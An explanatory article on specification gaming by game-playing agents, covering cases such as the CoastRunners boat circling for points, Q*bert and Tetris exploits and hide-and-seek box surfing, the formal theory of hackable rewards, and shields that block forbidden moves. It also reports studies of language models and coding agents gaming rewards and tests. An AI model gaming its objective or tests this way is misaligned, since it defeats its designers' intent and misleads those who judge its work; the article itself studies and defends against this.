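# Specification gaming by game-playing agents and methods for restricting it

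## What does it mean for a game-playing agent to game its specification?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task without achieving the outcome its designer intended. The term is used mainly in artificial intelligence research, where designers have to express a goal in a form that a program can optimise. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues compare the problem to the myth of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that this included his food. By 2020 they had collected around 60 examples from AI systems. Many authors call the same thing reward hacking, but Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner note in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) that some use that name only for exploits that arise during training, while others use it for any exploitation of a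 scoring rule.

Many of the clearest cases of specification gaming come from games. The player is an agent, meaning a program that chooses the moves, and the stated objective is usually the score.

### How an agent learns from reward

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an article on one way of restricting such agents, describes the basic cycle. The agent chooses an action, the environment returns a reward and an observation of the current state, and over many episodes of play the agent arrives at a policy. A state describes the game at one moment, which in a boat race would include the position and speed of every boat. An action is a move such as steering left. The reward is a number, which in games is usually the points just scored, and the policy is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state.

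The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write it as six items, (S, A, T, I, R, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action, and I gives the probabilities of the starting states. R is the reward function. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is normally below 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that still matters. For example, if a target reappears ten seconds after a boat hits it, the state must include the time since the last hit.

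A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each action in each state. One run through the game produces a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return of that run is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a point ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of a point now, and a point at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of a policy, J(π), is the return it earns on average. Training adjusts the policy in whatever direction seems to raise J(π). The designer's hopes for the game can influence training only through J(π). For example, if finishing a race earns nothing, finishing affects J(π) only through the points the boat collects on the way and the points it gives up if the race ends.

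### The boat that did not finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim well enough, so it included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games.

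The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing its movement to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than it could have earned by completing the course in the normal way. The post presents this as an illustration and doesn't give the number of runs or describe the human players, so the 20 per cent figure doesn't show how common such behaviour is. The example does show that ordinary training was enough for the agent to learn to score highly without racing as intended.

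Accounts differ on where the fault lay. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is extra reward that a designer gives along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. OpenAI, in its first-hand account, describes the points as the game's own score and the mistake as accepting that score as a stand-in for winning the race. The difference matters a little for the remedy, because a designer can withdraw their own bonus, but someone who trains an agent on an existing game often has to use the score the game provides.

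*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants (finish fast), the design specification is the proxy the designer builds in (points for targets), and the revealed specification is the resulting behaviour (circling in a lagoon).

Skalse and colleagues put the gap into symbols. Take two reward functions for the same game: a true one, R₁, which measures what the designer wants, and a proxy, R₂, which the agent maximises. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

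J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy and lowers the true value. In CoastRunners, π circles and π′ finishes.

An incomplete reward need not be hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it becomes hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2. Harmless omissions like the first are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may choose at random between actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does,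 or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The definition is strict, as they acknowledge, because a proxy counts as hackable if any policy change would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one, even if a given agent with limited training may never find that change.

### Bugs, bad play and wrong goals

The score in CoastRunners counted what it was supposed to count, and the learning algorithm raised the score, as it was designed to, so the agent's behavior did not require a malfunction. A program bug is different, because the code departs from what its author meant it to do. But an agent may also earn reward by exploiting a bug. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They count this as specification gaming because the designer had made a false assumption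 about the simulator's physics and the agent's reward depended on it.

Incompetent play, such as a boat circling because it cannot steer, is not specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming only if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. Incompetent play usually fails the second condition.

An agent can also behave well through incompetence, so even a well-designed score can't establish why it acted as it did. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports on language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, playing small grid games with a hidden safety score. In a game that tests whether the player resists interruption, the model Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score of 41.27. Its moves showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

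Specification gaming is hardest to distinguish from cases where an agent learns the wrong goal under a correct reward, since that agent also plays skilfully and produces an unwanted outcome. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a distinct failure. For example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but the training levels did not distinguish getting the coin from going right. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

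One way to tell the two failures apart is to look at the reward while the behaviour goes wrong. The CoastRunners agent outscored human players, while the CoinRun agent earned nothing when it missed the coin. Shah and colleagues describe a starker case in which an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and its total reward kept falling, even though it could observe that reward.

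The boundary depends on how much one counts as "the specification". Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, which would mean the CoinRun designers also misspecified their task. Counting only the reward seems more useful for thinking about restrictions, because flawed rewards and flawed training environments need different remedies. More varied levels helped in CoinRun, but they would do little for a boat whose score favours circling on every course.

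### Why the designer's intention decides

An unexpected strategy may also be what the designer hoped for. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in just the right position for AlphaGo to win.

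Krakovna and colleagues compare AlphaGo's Move 37 with the behavior of a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm's reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Both solutions surprised people and did well on the stated objective. The researchers place the two on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to distinguish such solutions. The difference is that Move 37 helped AlphaGo win, as its designers wanted, whereas flipping the block didn't produce the stack that the arm's designers wanted.

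The same behaviour can be gaming in one project and success in another. If an experiment is meant to test how well an algorithm maximises a score, then a boat that circles a lagoon collecting points has succeeded. Krakovna and colleagues make this point about the use of Atari games to compare algorithms. Designers should therefore write down what they want before they train anything. Otherwise they can decide afterwards whether to call a result gaming or creativity, depending on whether it embarrasses or impresses them. Restrictions on an agent can also prevent good play, since a rule that forbids everything a human player would not do would have ruled out AlphaGo's Move 37.

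### Why researchers study this in games

Games have an explicit score. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced a platform on which AI models compete at games, recommends games for their "clear, unambiguous signal of success". A clear signal can still reward the wrong behaviour, as it did in CoastRunners. An explicit score is useful for research on specification gaming because researchers know exactly what number the agent maximised.

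Agents can also play a game many times, and their failures in a simulator, such as a boat catching fire, harm no one. AlphaGo played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. For similar reasons, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) recommends games as controlled settings for evaluating the safety of agents.

The intended way to play is usually clear as well, and researchers can sometimes write it down as a second score. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) does this in a set of small games on a grid. The agent receives a visible reward, but the researchers judge it by a hidden performance function that covers both the task and the safety of the agent's behaviour. An agent that earns a high reward but scores badly on the performance function has gamed its specification, and the researchers can measure by how much. The 2026 tests of language models mentioned above use the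 same method.

Games provide weaker evidence about other settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues regard some earlier test suites as toyish, and built theirs largely around tasks such as data entry and recording sales. Rudner and Toner worry most about misspecifications that do not show up in tests, such as a recommendation system that keeps users engaged by serving some of them extremist content. If a restriction fails in a game, that is a strong reason to doubt it will work elsewhere, but success in a game is weaker evidence that it will.

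### Where a restriction can act

A designer who cannot write a perfect scoring rule can still restrict the agent in four ways: by limiting its moves, changing its reward, constraining the form of its policy, or changing its instructions.

A restriction on moves checks each action before it takes effect. The best-known device is the shield, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes as a layer that monitors the agent's chosen action and overrides it if it is unsafe. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a variant that removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Such a check can be absolute, but it requires a source of knowledge about which moves are bad, such as a model of the game or a human supervisor. It also need not change the score, so if circling earned points before, it still earns them wherever the check fails to block it.

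A restriction on the reward changes what training maximises. The designer can subtract points for unwanted actions, add points for following a rule during play, or have the agent maximise its score while keeping a separate measure of unwanted behaviour within a limit. Penalties are the simplest of these to add but the least dependable. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) classes them as a soft mechanism that still allows violations, particularly early in training. A badly tuned penalty may fail to prevent violations, or may make the agent too cautious to play well.

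Restricting the form of the policy narrows the set of policies that training can produce, for example to short programs that a person can read before the agent plays. Skalse and colleagues give this idea some abstract support by showing that for any finite set of policies, there is at least one nontrivial, unhackable pair of rewards that do not rank the policies identically. However, the designer's score and intention may not form such a pair, and a readable policy helps only if somebody reads it and spots the problem.

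Restrictions written into the instructions suit players that can read, which in practice means language models. The designer states the rule alongside the objective and relies on the model to follow it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried this outside games, explicitly telling models not to exploit particular features of their environment. This substantially reduced specification gaming but did not eliminate it.

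## What unintended ways of scoring have agents found, and why do they pay?

To restrict an agent, a designer needs to know how the unwanted strategy earns points. In most documented cases from games, the agent relied on a reward it could collect repeatedly, a bug in the game, a way to delay losing, or a gap in the simulated physics.

### Rewards that come back

The boat in CoastRunners could keep circling because its targets kept reappearing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a simplified version of that race on a small grid. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The hidden performance function measures clockwise motion around the track minus anticlockwise motion. An agent that repeatedly steps on and off a single arrow tile earns as much reward as one that races, but makes no progress around the track.

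Two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, each trained for a million steps with 20 random seeds. The results exclude the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to earn a high reward by stepping back and forth instead of racing. This behaviour earned no more than racing did, but it is presumably easier to learn than a whole lap, so equal reward was enough to produce the failure.

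An agent can also keep scoring by repeatedly losing a life. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play eight Atari games with an evolution strategy. In each round, this method added random noise to each of 798 copies of the current network, had each copy play one game, and took a weighted average of the 50 that scored highest. In Q\*bert, where the player hops between platforms to avoid enemies, one agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the platform. The enemy followed and died, which gave the agent enough points to regain the lost life, and the agent kept repeating the cycle.

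This was possible because the researchers let each training episode run across several lives, so that the agent could learn strategies lasting longer than one life. If the episode had ended at the first death, the agent could have gained points from the jump at most once.

In Alien, another of their agents picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where new enemies appeared to collect points for eliminating them. Chrabaszcz and colleagues link such behavior to the size of the bonuses. Some reinforcement learning experiments cap every reward, so that a large bonus counts no more than a small one. Their experiments did not cap rewards, and large bonuses sometimes drew the agent away from the main aim of the game.

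*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions similar loops that other researchers found. Toromanoff and colleagues saw agents in Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist repeat a poor route that kept yielding a small reward. Christiano and colleagues trained a Pong agent on a reward learned from human judgements, and the agent hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.

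### Faults in the game program

The evolution strategy also found a bug in Q\*bert. After completing the first level, the agent jumped from platform to platform in a seemingly random pattern. For reasons the researchers did not know, the game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million points before the episode reached its limit of 25,000 steps.

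When the same network played 30 games from different starting conditions, the trick failed in 22 of them, which ended with low scores. It could still account for most of the average, because eight games at a million points each would alone bring the mean over 30 games to about 267,000. The best of the three five-hour training runs averaged 263,242 points, while the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Unreliable exploits are also easy to miss in testing. Someone who watched three games by this agent would have had about a 39 per cent chance of seeing only low scores.

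Pan and colleagues found a bug in Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. They rewarded the agent for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents halted the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, which earned them a high reward for doing nothing.

Exploiting a bug can also serve the designer's purpose. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games. In Super Mario Bros., Mario kills an enemy by landing on it, but the game also counts a collision as a landing if he is underneath the enemy and moving downwards. The program used this to survive a collision and bounce up to a platform it could not otherwise have reached. This does not count as specification gaming, since the aim was to get through the level.

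### Putting off a loss

Murphy's program has two parts and does not use reinforcement learning. The first part examines a short recording of human play to find locations in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory whose values tend to rise, such as those holding the score, the level number or Mario's position. It combines these into many rough measures of progress. The second part plays the game by simulating about 40 short continuations, testing each against a range of possible futures, and choosing one that makes the measures rise.

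In Tetris, placing a piece earns a few points immediately, so the program stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a line. It paused the game indefinitely just before the next piece would have ended it.

The program also paused Bubble Bobble when the player was in danger. On its last life, it waited for about a thousand frames until its search found a promising future, then unpaused and quickly killed three monsters. Murphy suspects that paused states looked like modest progress because some values in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising. The program could press pause because the recorded player had done so to get through the opening menus. Murphy considered banning the button, but disliked that solution and suggested letting the program skip a turn instead.

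Discounting gives a reinforcement learner a similar incentive. Suppose losing subtracts 10 points and the discount factor is 0.99. A loss on the next step counts as −9.9, a loss 100 steps away counts as about −3.7, and a loss that never happens counts as 0. If the agent expects to lose whatever it does and can score few points before then, pausing the game forever is the best available policy.

### Gaps in the simulated physics

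Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The agents learned by competing against one another (self-play), using proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. After a preparation phase, the hiders earned 1 point at each step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. An agent that strayed too far outside the play area lost 10 points.

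After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to get in using ramps, and 10 million later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it could move the box too. The paper gives no separate score for surfing, but each step in which it exposed a hider was worth 2 points more to the seekers than a step in which everyone stayed hidden.

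The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter. This restricted the seekers in a way the designers had not thought of, but the hiders' reward continued to fall. Baker and colleagues think this was because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. Opponents are also not rewarded for keeping the game as the designer intended, and the hiders had exploits of their own, such as running away from the play area while using boxes as shields. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote in its announcement that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways.

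In one variant of the game, a penalty slowed down a strategy without removing it. The hiders had to protect food from the seekers, and the researchers hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, and trapped them there with boxes. The hiders learned this after 35 billion samples of experience without a penalty, about 70 billion when they were penalised for going too near the walls after the preparation phase, and 140 billion when the penalty applied throughout the episode. In the last case, they learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers with a long box. The penalty was meant to keep the hiders near the food, not to prevent trapping, so this is not a direct test of a restriction.

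### Why circling beats finishing: an invented boat race

A small invented race shows how a modest reward that comes back can beat a larger one that doesn't. From the start, the boat can reach the finish in 40 steps, which earns 20 points and ends the game. Or it can follow a loop of 8 steps that brings it back to the start and earns 3 points each time, for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two policies are worth:

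Finishing: 20 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 13.4

Looping: 3 × 0.99⁸ + 3 × 0.99¹⁶ + … = 3 × 0.99⁸ / (1 − 0.99⁸) ≈ 35.8

Looping gives a much higher return, even though finishing gives nearly seven times as many points as one loop. Finishing would give the higher return only if it were worth more than 35.8 / 0.99⁴⁰, or about 54 points.

The agent has no reason to loop for a while and then finish. After each loop it is back at the start with the same options, so if one loop was worth doing, another is too. If the prize for finishing is 53 points, the best policy never finishes, and if it is 54, the best policy goes straight to the finish line.

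Changing the discount factor would not help. Write x for γ⁸, the present value of a point one loop away. Finishing is worth more than looping only if 20x⁵ > 3x/(1 − x), which simplifies to x⁴(1 − x) > 0.15. The left side peaks at about 0.082, at x = 0.8. If the agent discounts heavily, the distant finish is worth almost nothing, and if it discounts lightly, the endless loop is worth a great deal. The prize would have to be at least 37 points before any discount factor favoured finishing.

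A time limit helps only if it is tight. Suppose the race stops after 100 steps and there is no discounting. The boat then scores the most by looping seven times and finishing at step 96, for 21 + 20 = 41 points. Someone who checked only whether the boat finished would see nothing wrong. A limit of 47 steps would solve the problem, because the boat would have no time to loop and then finish, and looping alone would earn only 15 points.

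Another remedy is to change the bonus. *AI Safety Gridworlds* attributes the fault in its own boat race partly to a reward that is not "potential shaped", a term from work by Ng, Harada and Russell. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state a number Φ, such as its closeness to the finish, and gives a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. The boat then gains points when it moves towards the finish and loses them when it moves away. If Φ is 0 once the game ends, the discounted bonuses over a whole run add up to −Φ(start) whatever route the boat takes, so looping earns no extra bonus. But this only works if the 3 points are the designer's own bonus and not part of the game's score.

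### When is a score safe to maximise?

Recall that a proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if they rank two policies in opposite orders. In the invented race, let the true reward be 1 point for finishing and nothing for anything else. With a prize of 20 points, the pair is plainly hackable, since the proxy prefers looping and the true reward prefers finishing. Raising the prize to 54 makes finishing the best policy on both measures, but doesn't make the pair unhackable:

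| Policy | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Finish in 40 steps | 36.1 | 0.67 |
| Loop for ever | 35.8 | 0 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once, then finish or stay | 18.1 | 0.33 |

If the first three policies were the only ones, the pair would be unhackable, because the rewards never rank two of those policies in opposite orders. Adding the coin toss makes the pair hackable, because the proxy ranks it below looping and the true reward ranks it above.

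The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this example. It assumes a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, all of them reachable, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It covers any set of policies that contains an open set, including the set of all policies. Containing an open set means, roughly, that the set includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from it. On any such set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in the two uninteresting cases already described, where both rewards rank the policies identically or one of them makes all the policies equal.

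The proof relies on the fact that a policy's value is a sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state. In the space of these visit counts, policies of equal value lie on flat, parallel surfaces. Two different rewards generally give surfaces at different angles, so from any interior point there is a direction that increases the policy's value under one reward and decreases it under the other.

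The problem remains under two natural restrictions on the set of policies, because Skalse and colleagues prove that both restricted sets still contain open sets. A designer might consider only policies that come close to the highest proxy value, since a good learner should find one of those, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, with a little randomness for exploration.

For finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, more interesting unhackable reward pairs do exist. Every true reward has at least one such partner, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. The choice can be narrow, though. In an example with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, only one pair of policies could be given equal value without making all four equal, and which pair depended on the original ranking. For infinite sets that contain no open set, the question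 is only partly settled. One example allows a useful simplification of the reward, and another does not.

Suppose a shield replaces forbidden moves but lets the agent choose among the rest with any probabilities. The shielded game is then another Markov decision process, so the theorem seems to apply to it too. The shield can still help by removing the loop, but it does not make the remaining differences between the score and the intended goal harmless.

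The definition of hackability is strict, but some of the disagreements it covers matter in practice. With a prize of 54 points, a boat that finishes in 41 steps scores slightly less than one that loops. An agent that has not yet found the fastest route would therefore score higher by looping, even though the best policy overall is the intended one.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that starts from a reference policy, such as the way people currently play. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if maximising it leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy earns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues. If the reference boat finishes in 60 steps, the race is hackable with a prize of 20 points but not with a prize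 of 54. This definition is closer to what most designers want to know, but they can infer little from it about an agent that stops learning before it reaches the best policy.

### Do more capable agents game more?

Pan and colleagues tested this by training agents of varying capability on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulators. They mainly varied the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulator, and compared the proxy reward with a true reward that was not used in training. The table shows the results as the networks grew.

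| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
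| COVID policy | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The clearest sudden fall came in a simulation of cars joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the other cars. Networks above a certain size instead stopped their car on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the motorway were more numerous and no longer had to slow down. But the average journey took longer, because the stopped car never arrived. Pan and colleagues call such a shift a phase transition. Tests on only the smaller networks would have given little warning of it.

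Early tests of the proxy might not have revealed the problem either. In most tasks, the proxy and true reward were positively correlated both early in training and later, when the agent was gaming the proxy. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their choices with those of a trusted policy. On a scale where guessing scores 50 per cent, each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task.

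Their evidence from Riverraid, the one video game they tested, is weaker. Larger networks did not lower the true reward under either proxy. When the proxy penalised shooting and the true reward was the game score, larger networks shot less but flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. In the other task, where the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell as training continued. The sudden falls all came from the traffic and COVID simulators, and the game results mainly show that an agent can train for too long on a flawed score.

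Hide-and-seek provides some indirect evidence that specification gaming is linked to scale. When Baker and colleagues trained agents with small batches of 8,000 or 16,000 samples, the hiders never reached the stage of locking away the ramps, which comes before box surfing. Small-scale training would therefore have made the simulator look safer than it was.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold in language models similar to the one in the traffic simulation. In its test environment, visible hacking appeared only in models large enough to show a measurable grasp of how the evaluator would judge an answer. *Countdown-Code* (2026) concludes that architecture and the data used in early training matter as well as size. In its experiments, Llama3.1-8B never learned to exploit the flawed reward, even after preliminary training on data that included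 examples of hacking, while other models of about the same size did.

More optimisation of a proxy reward did not always lower the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied a method that samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. As the number of samples grew, the true reward sometimes fell from the start. In other cases it stayed flat or fell, then suddenly rose at high sample counts.

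Two studies found that stronger models gamed less. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, then measured how much worse their programs did on hidden tests than on the visible ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models, but even the strongest had one. Weak and strong models did almost equally well on the visible tests, so only the hidden tests showed the difference. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that larger models hacked less, but a 32-billion-parameter model still hacked at a rate of 11.9 per cent under the better of two reward designs.

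These results do not necessarily contradict the traffic experiment. The traffic controller received only the positions and speeds of nearby cars and a reward for average speed, so it had no information that people wanted short journeys. A larger network could use its extra capacity only to raise the proxy. A coding agent can read the specification, and a stronger one can better work out what it asks for. Most game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning are closer to the traffic controller, because the score is their only information about what people want.

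## How does a shield block a forbidden move, and how well has it worked in video games?

A shield, the best-known restriction on an agent's moves, is a reactive controller, meaning it responds only to the current state and the proposed move, with at most a small memory of the past. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), drawing on earlier work on enforcing rules in running systems. The designer supplies a rule and a rough model of the game, and an algorithm computes the shield from these before training starts.

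### From a rule to an automaton

The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". If p and q are statements about a single moment of the game, then:

- X p means that p holds at the next step.
- G p means that p holds now and at every later step.
- F p means that p holds now or at some later step.
- p U q means that q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before then.

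For example, G(¬crash) means that the boat never crashes.

The rule must be a safety property, which has the form "this must never happen". Any run that breaks such a rule does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing the agent does afterwards can make the run acceptable. Safety properties can refer to the past. In one example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a valve that opens must stay open for at least three seconds.

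Suppose the designer of the invented boat race puts a checkpoint on the course, somewhere between the start and the finish, and adds the rule "no second hit on a target before the next checkpoint". In temporal logic this becomes:

G(hit → X(¬hit W checkpoint))

The symbol W stands for "weak until". It works like U, except that the awaited event does not have to happen. With U, the rule would also require the boat to reach a checkpoint after every hit, and no finite stretch of play could prove that the boat would never reach one.

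Standard algorithms translate such a formula into a safety automaton, a small machine that reads the events of the game one step at a time and changes state accordingly. The boat's rule needs three states:

| Current state | After a hit | After a checkpoint | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free (at the start of the race) | Used | Free | Free |
| Used | Violation | Free | Used |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

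Until a violation occurs, the automaton stores a single fact, which is whether the boat has hit a target since the last checkpoint.

### From the automaton to the blocked move

The automaton on its own detects a violation only when it happens. To prevent one, the shield also needs a model of where each move can lead, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. The model can leave out details irrelevant to the rule, such as the points in the boat race, but it must include everything that can happen in the parts of the game it covers.

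Suppose the loop in the boat race runs through a channel too narrow to turn in, so a boat that enters it has to complete all eight steps. The boat hits the target on the last step, as it arrives back at the start. At the start, the boat can enter the loop, set off down the course or stay where it is.

The algorithm pairs every position in the model with every state of the automaton and treats the result as a game between two players, the agent and the environment. The agent picks the moves. The environment represents everything the agent does not control and can pick any outcome the model permits, however unlikely. The agent wins if play never reaches a violation.

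*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains how to solve this game by working backwards. The algorithm starts with the set of states in which a violation has occurred. It then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force play into the set, until no more can be added. The states never added to the set form the winning region. From each of them, the agent has at least one move that keeps it in the region whatever the environment does. The shield allows every such move and blocks all others. The running time is proportional to the size of the game graph.

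In the boat race, the algorithm starts with Violation in the set. It first adds the position one step before the target, paired with Used, because the boat there can only go forward into a second hit. It adds the position before that next, and after seven rounds the set includes all seven positions inside the loop, each paired with Used. It never adds the start paired with Used, because the boat there can still stay put or set off down the course. The shield therefore blocks only one move, which is entering the loop when the boat has already hit a target since the last checkpoint. This stops the boat eight steps before the forbidden hit.

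Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the same lookahead with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because 6 more litres could arrive before it can close, possibly with nothing flowing out. The combined game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

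### What the rule does to the boat race

With the discount factor of 0.99 used before, the main policies are worth:

| Policy | Value | Does the shield allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loop for ever | 35.8 | No |
| Loop once, then finish | 15.1 | Yes |
| Finish at once | 13.4 | Yes |
| Loop once, then stay at the start | 2.8 | Yes |

Without the shield, finishing the race beat looping only if the prize for finishing exceeded about 54 points. With the shield, the best allowed policy finishes the race for any positive prize, because the boat can earn nothing else after one hit. This assumes that the boat does not turn back after the checkpoint for another hit, which the rule would permit.

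The boat still does not behave quite as the designer wanted. It makes one detour and finishes at step 48 instead of step 40, because the target earns it 2.8 while the delay reduces its discounted prize money by about 1.0. A stricter rule, such as "no hits before the first checkpoint", would remove the detour.

### Offering safe moves or correcting the chosen one

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A pre-emptive shield acts before the agent chooses and gives it a list of the allowed moves. If the agent chooses at random according to its policy, the shield sets the probability of each forbidden move to zero and scales up the others. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) writes this as

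π′(a | s) = π(a | s) · S(s, a) / Z,

where S(s, a) is 1 for an allowed move and 0 for a forbidden one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Say the boat is at the start after one hit, and its policy gives 0.80 to the loop, 0.15 to the course and 0.05 to staying put. With the loop blocked, the probabilities become 0.75 for the course and 0.25 for staying put.

A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the move only if it is forbidden. It works with any learning algorithm, and even with an agent that has finished learning. To interfere less, the shield can take a ranked list of moves from the agent and carry out the highest-ranked one that is allowed. A pre-emptive shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden moves, though several common algorithms now have versions that do.

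When the boat proposes the loop and the shield sends it down the course instead, the learning algorithm can either penalise the proposal or credit it with the reward that followed. If it credits the proposal, the boat may learn that choosing the loop leads to the 20-point prize. Its policy would then contain the forbidden move, which does no harm as long as the shield keeps replacing it. A penalty discourages the forbidden move but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to remain active after training in both cases. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends linking the reward to the move that the shield carried out, because the correction can otherwise disrupt what the agent learns about its moves.

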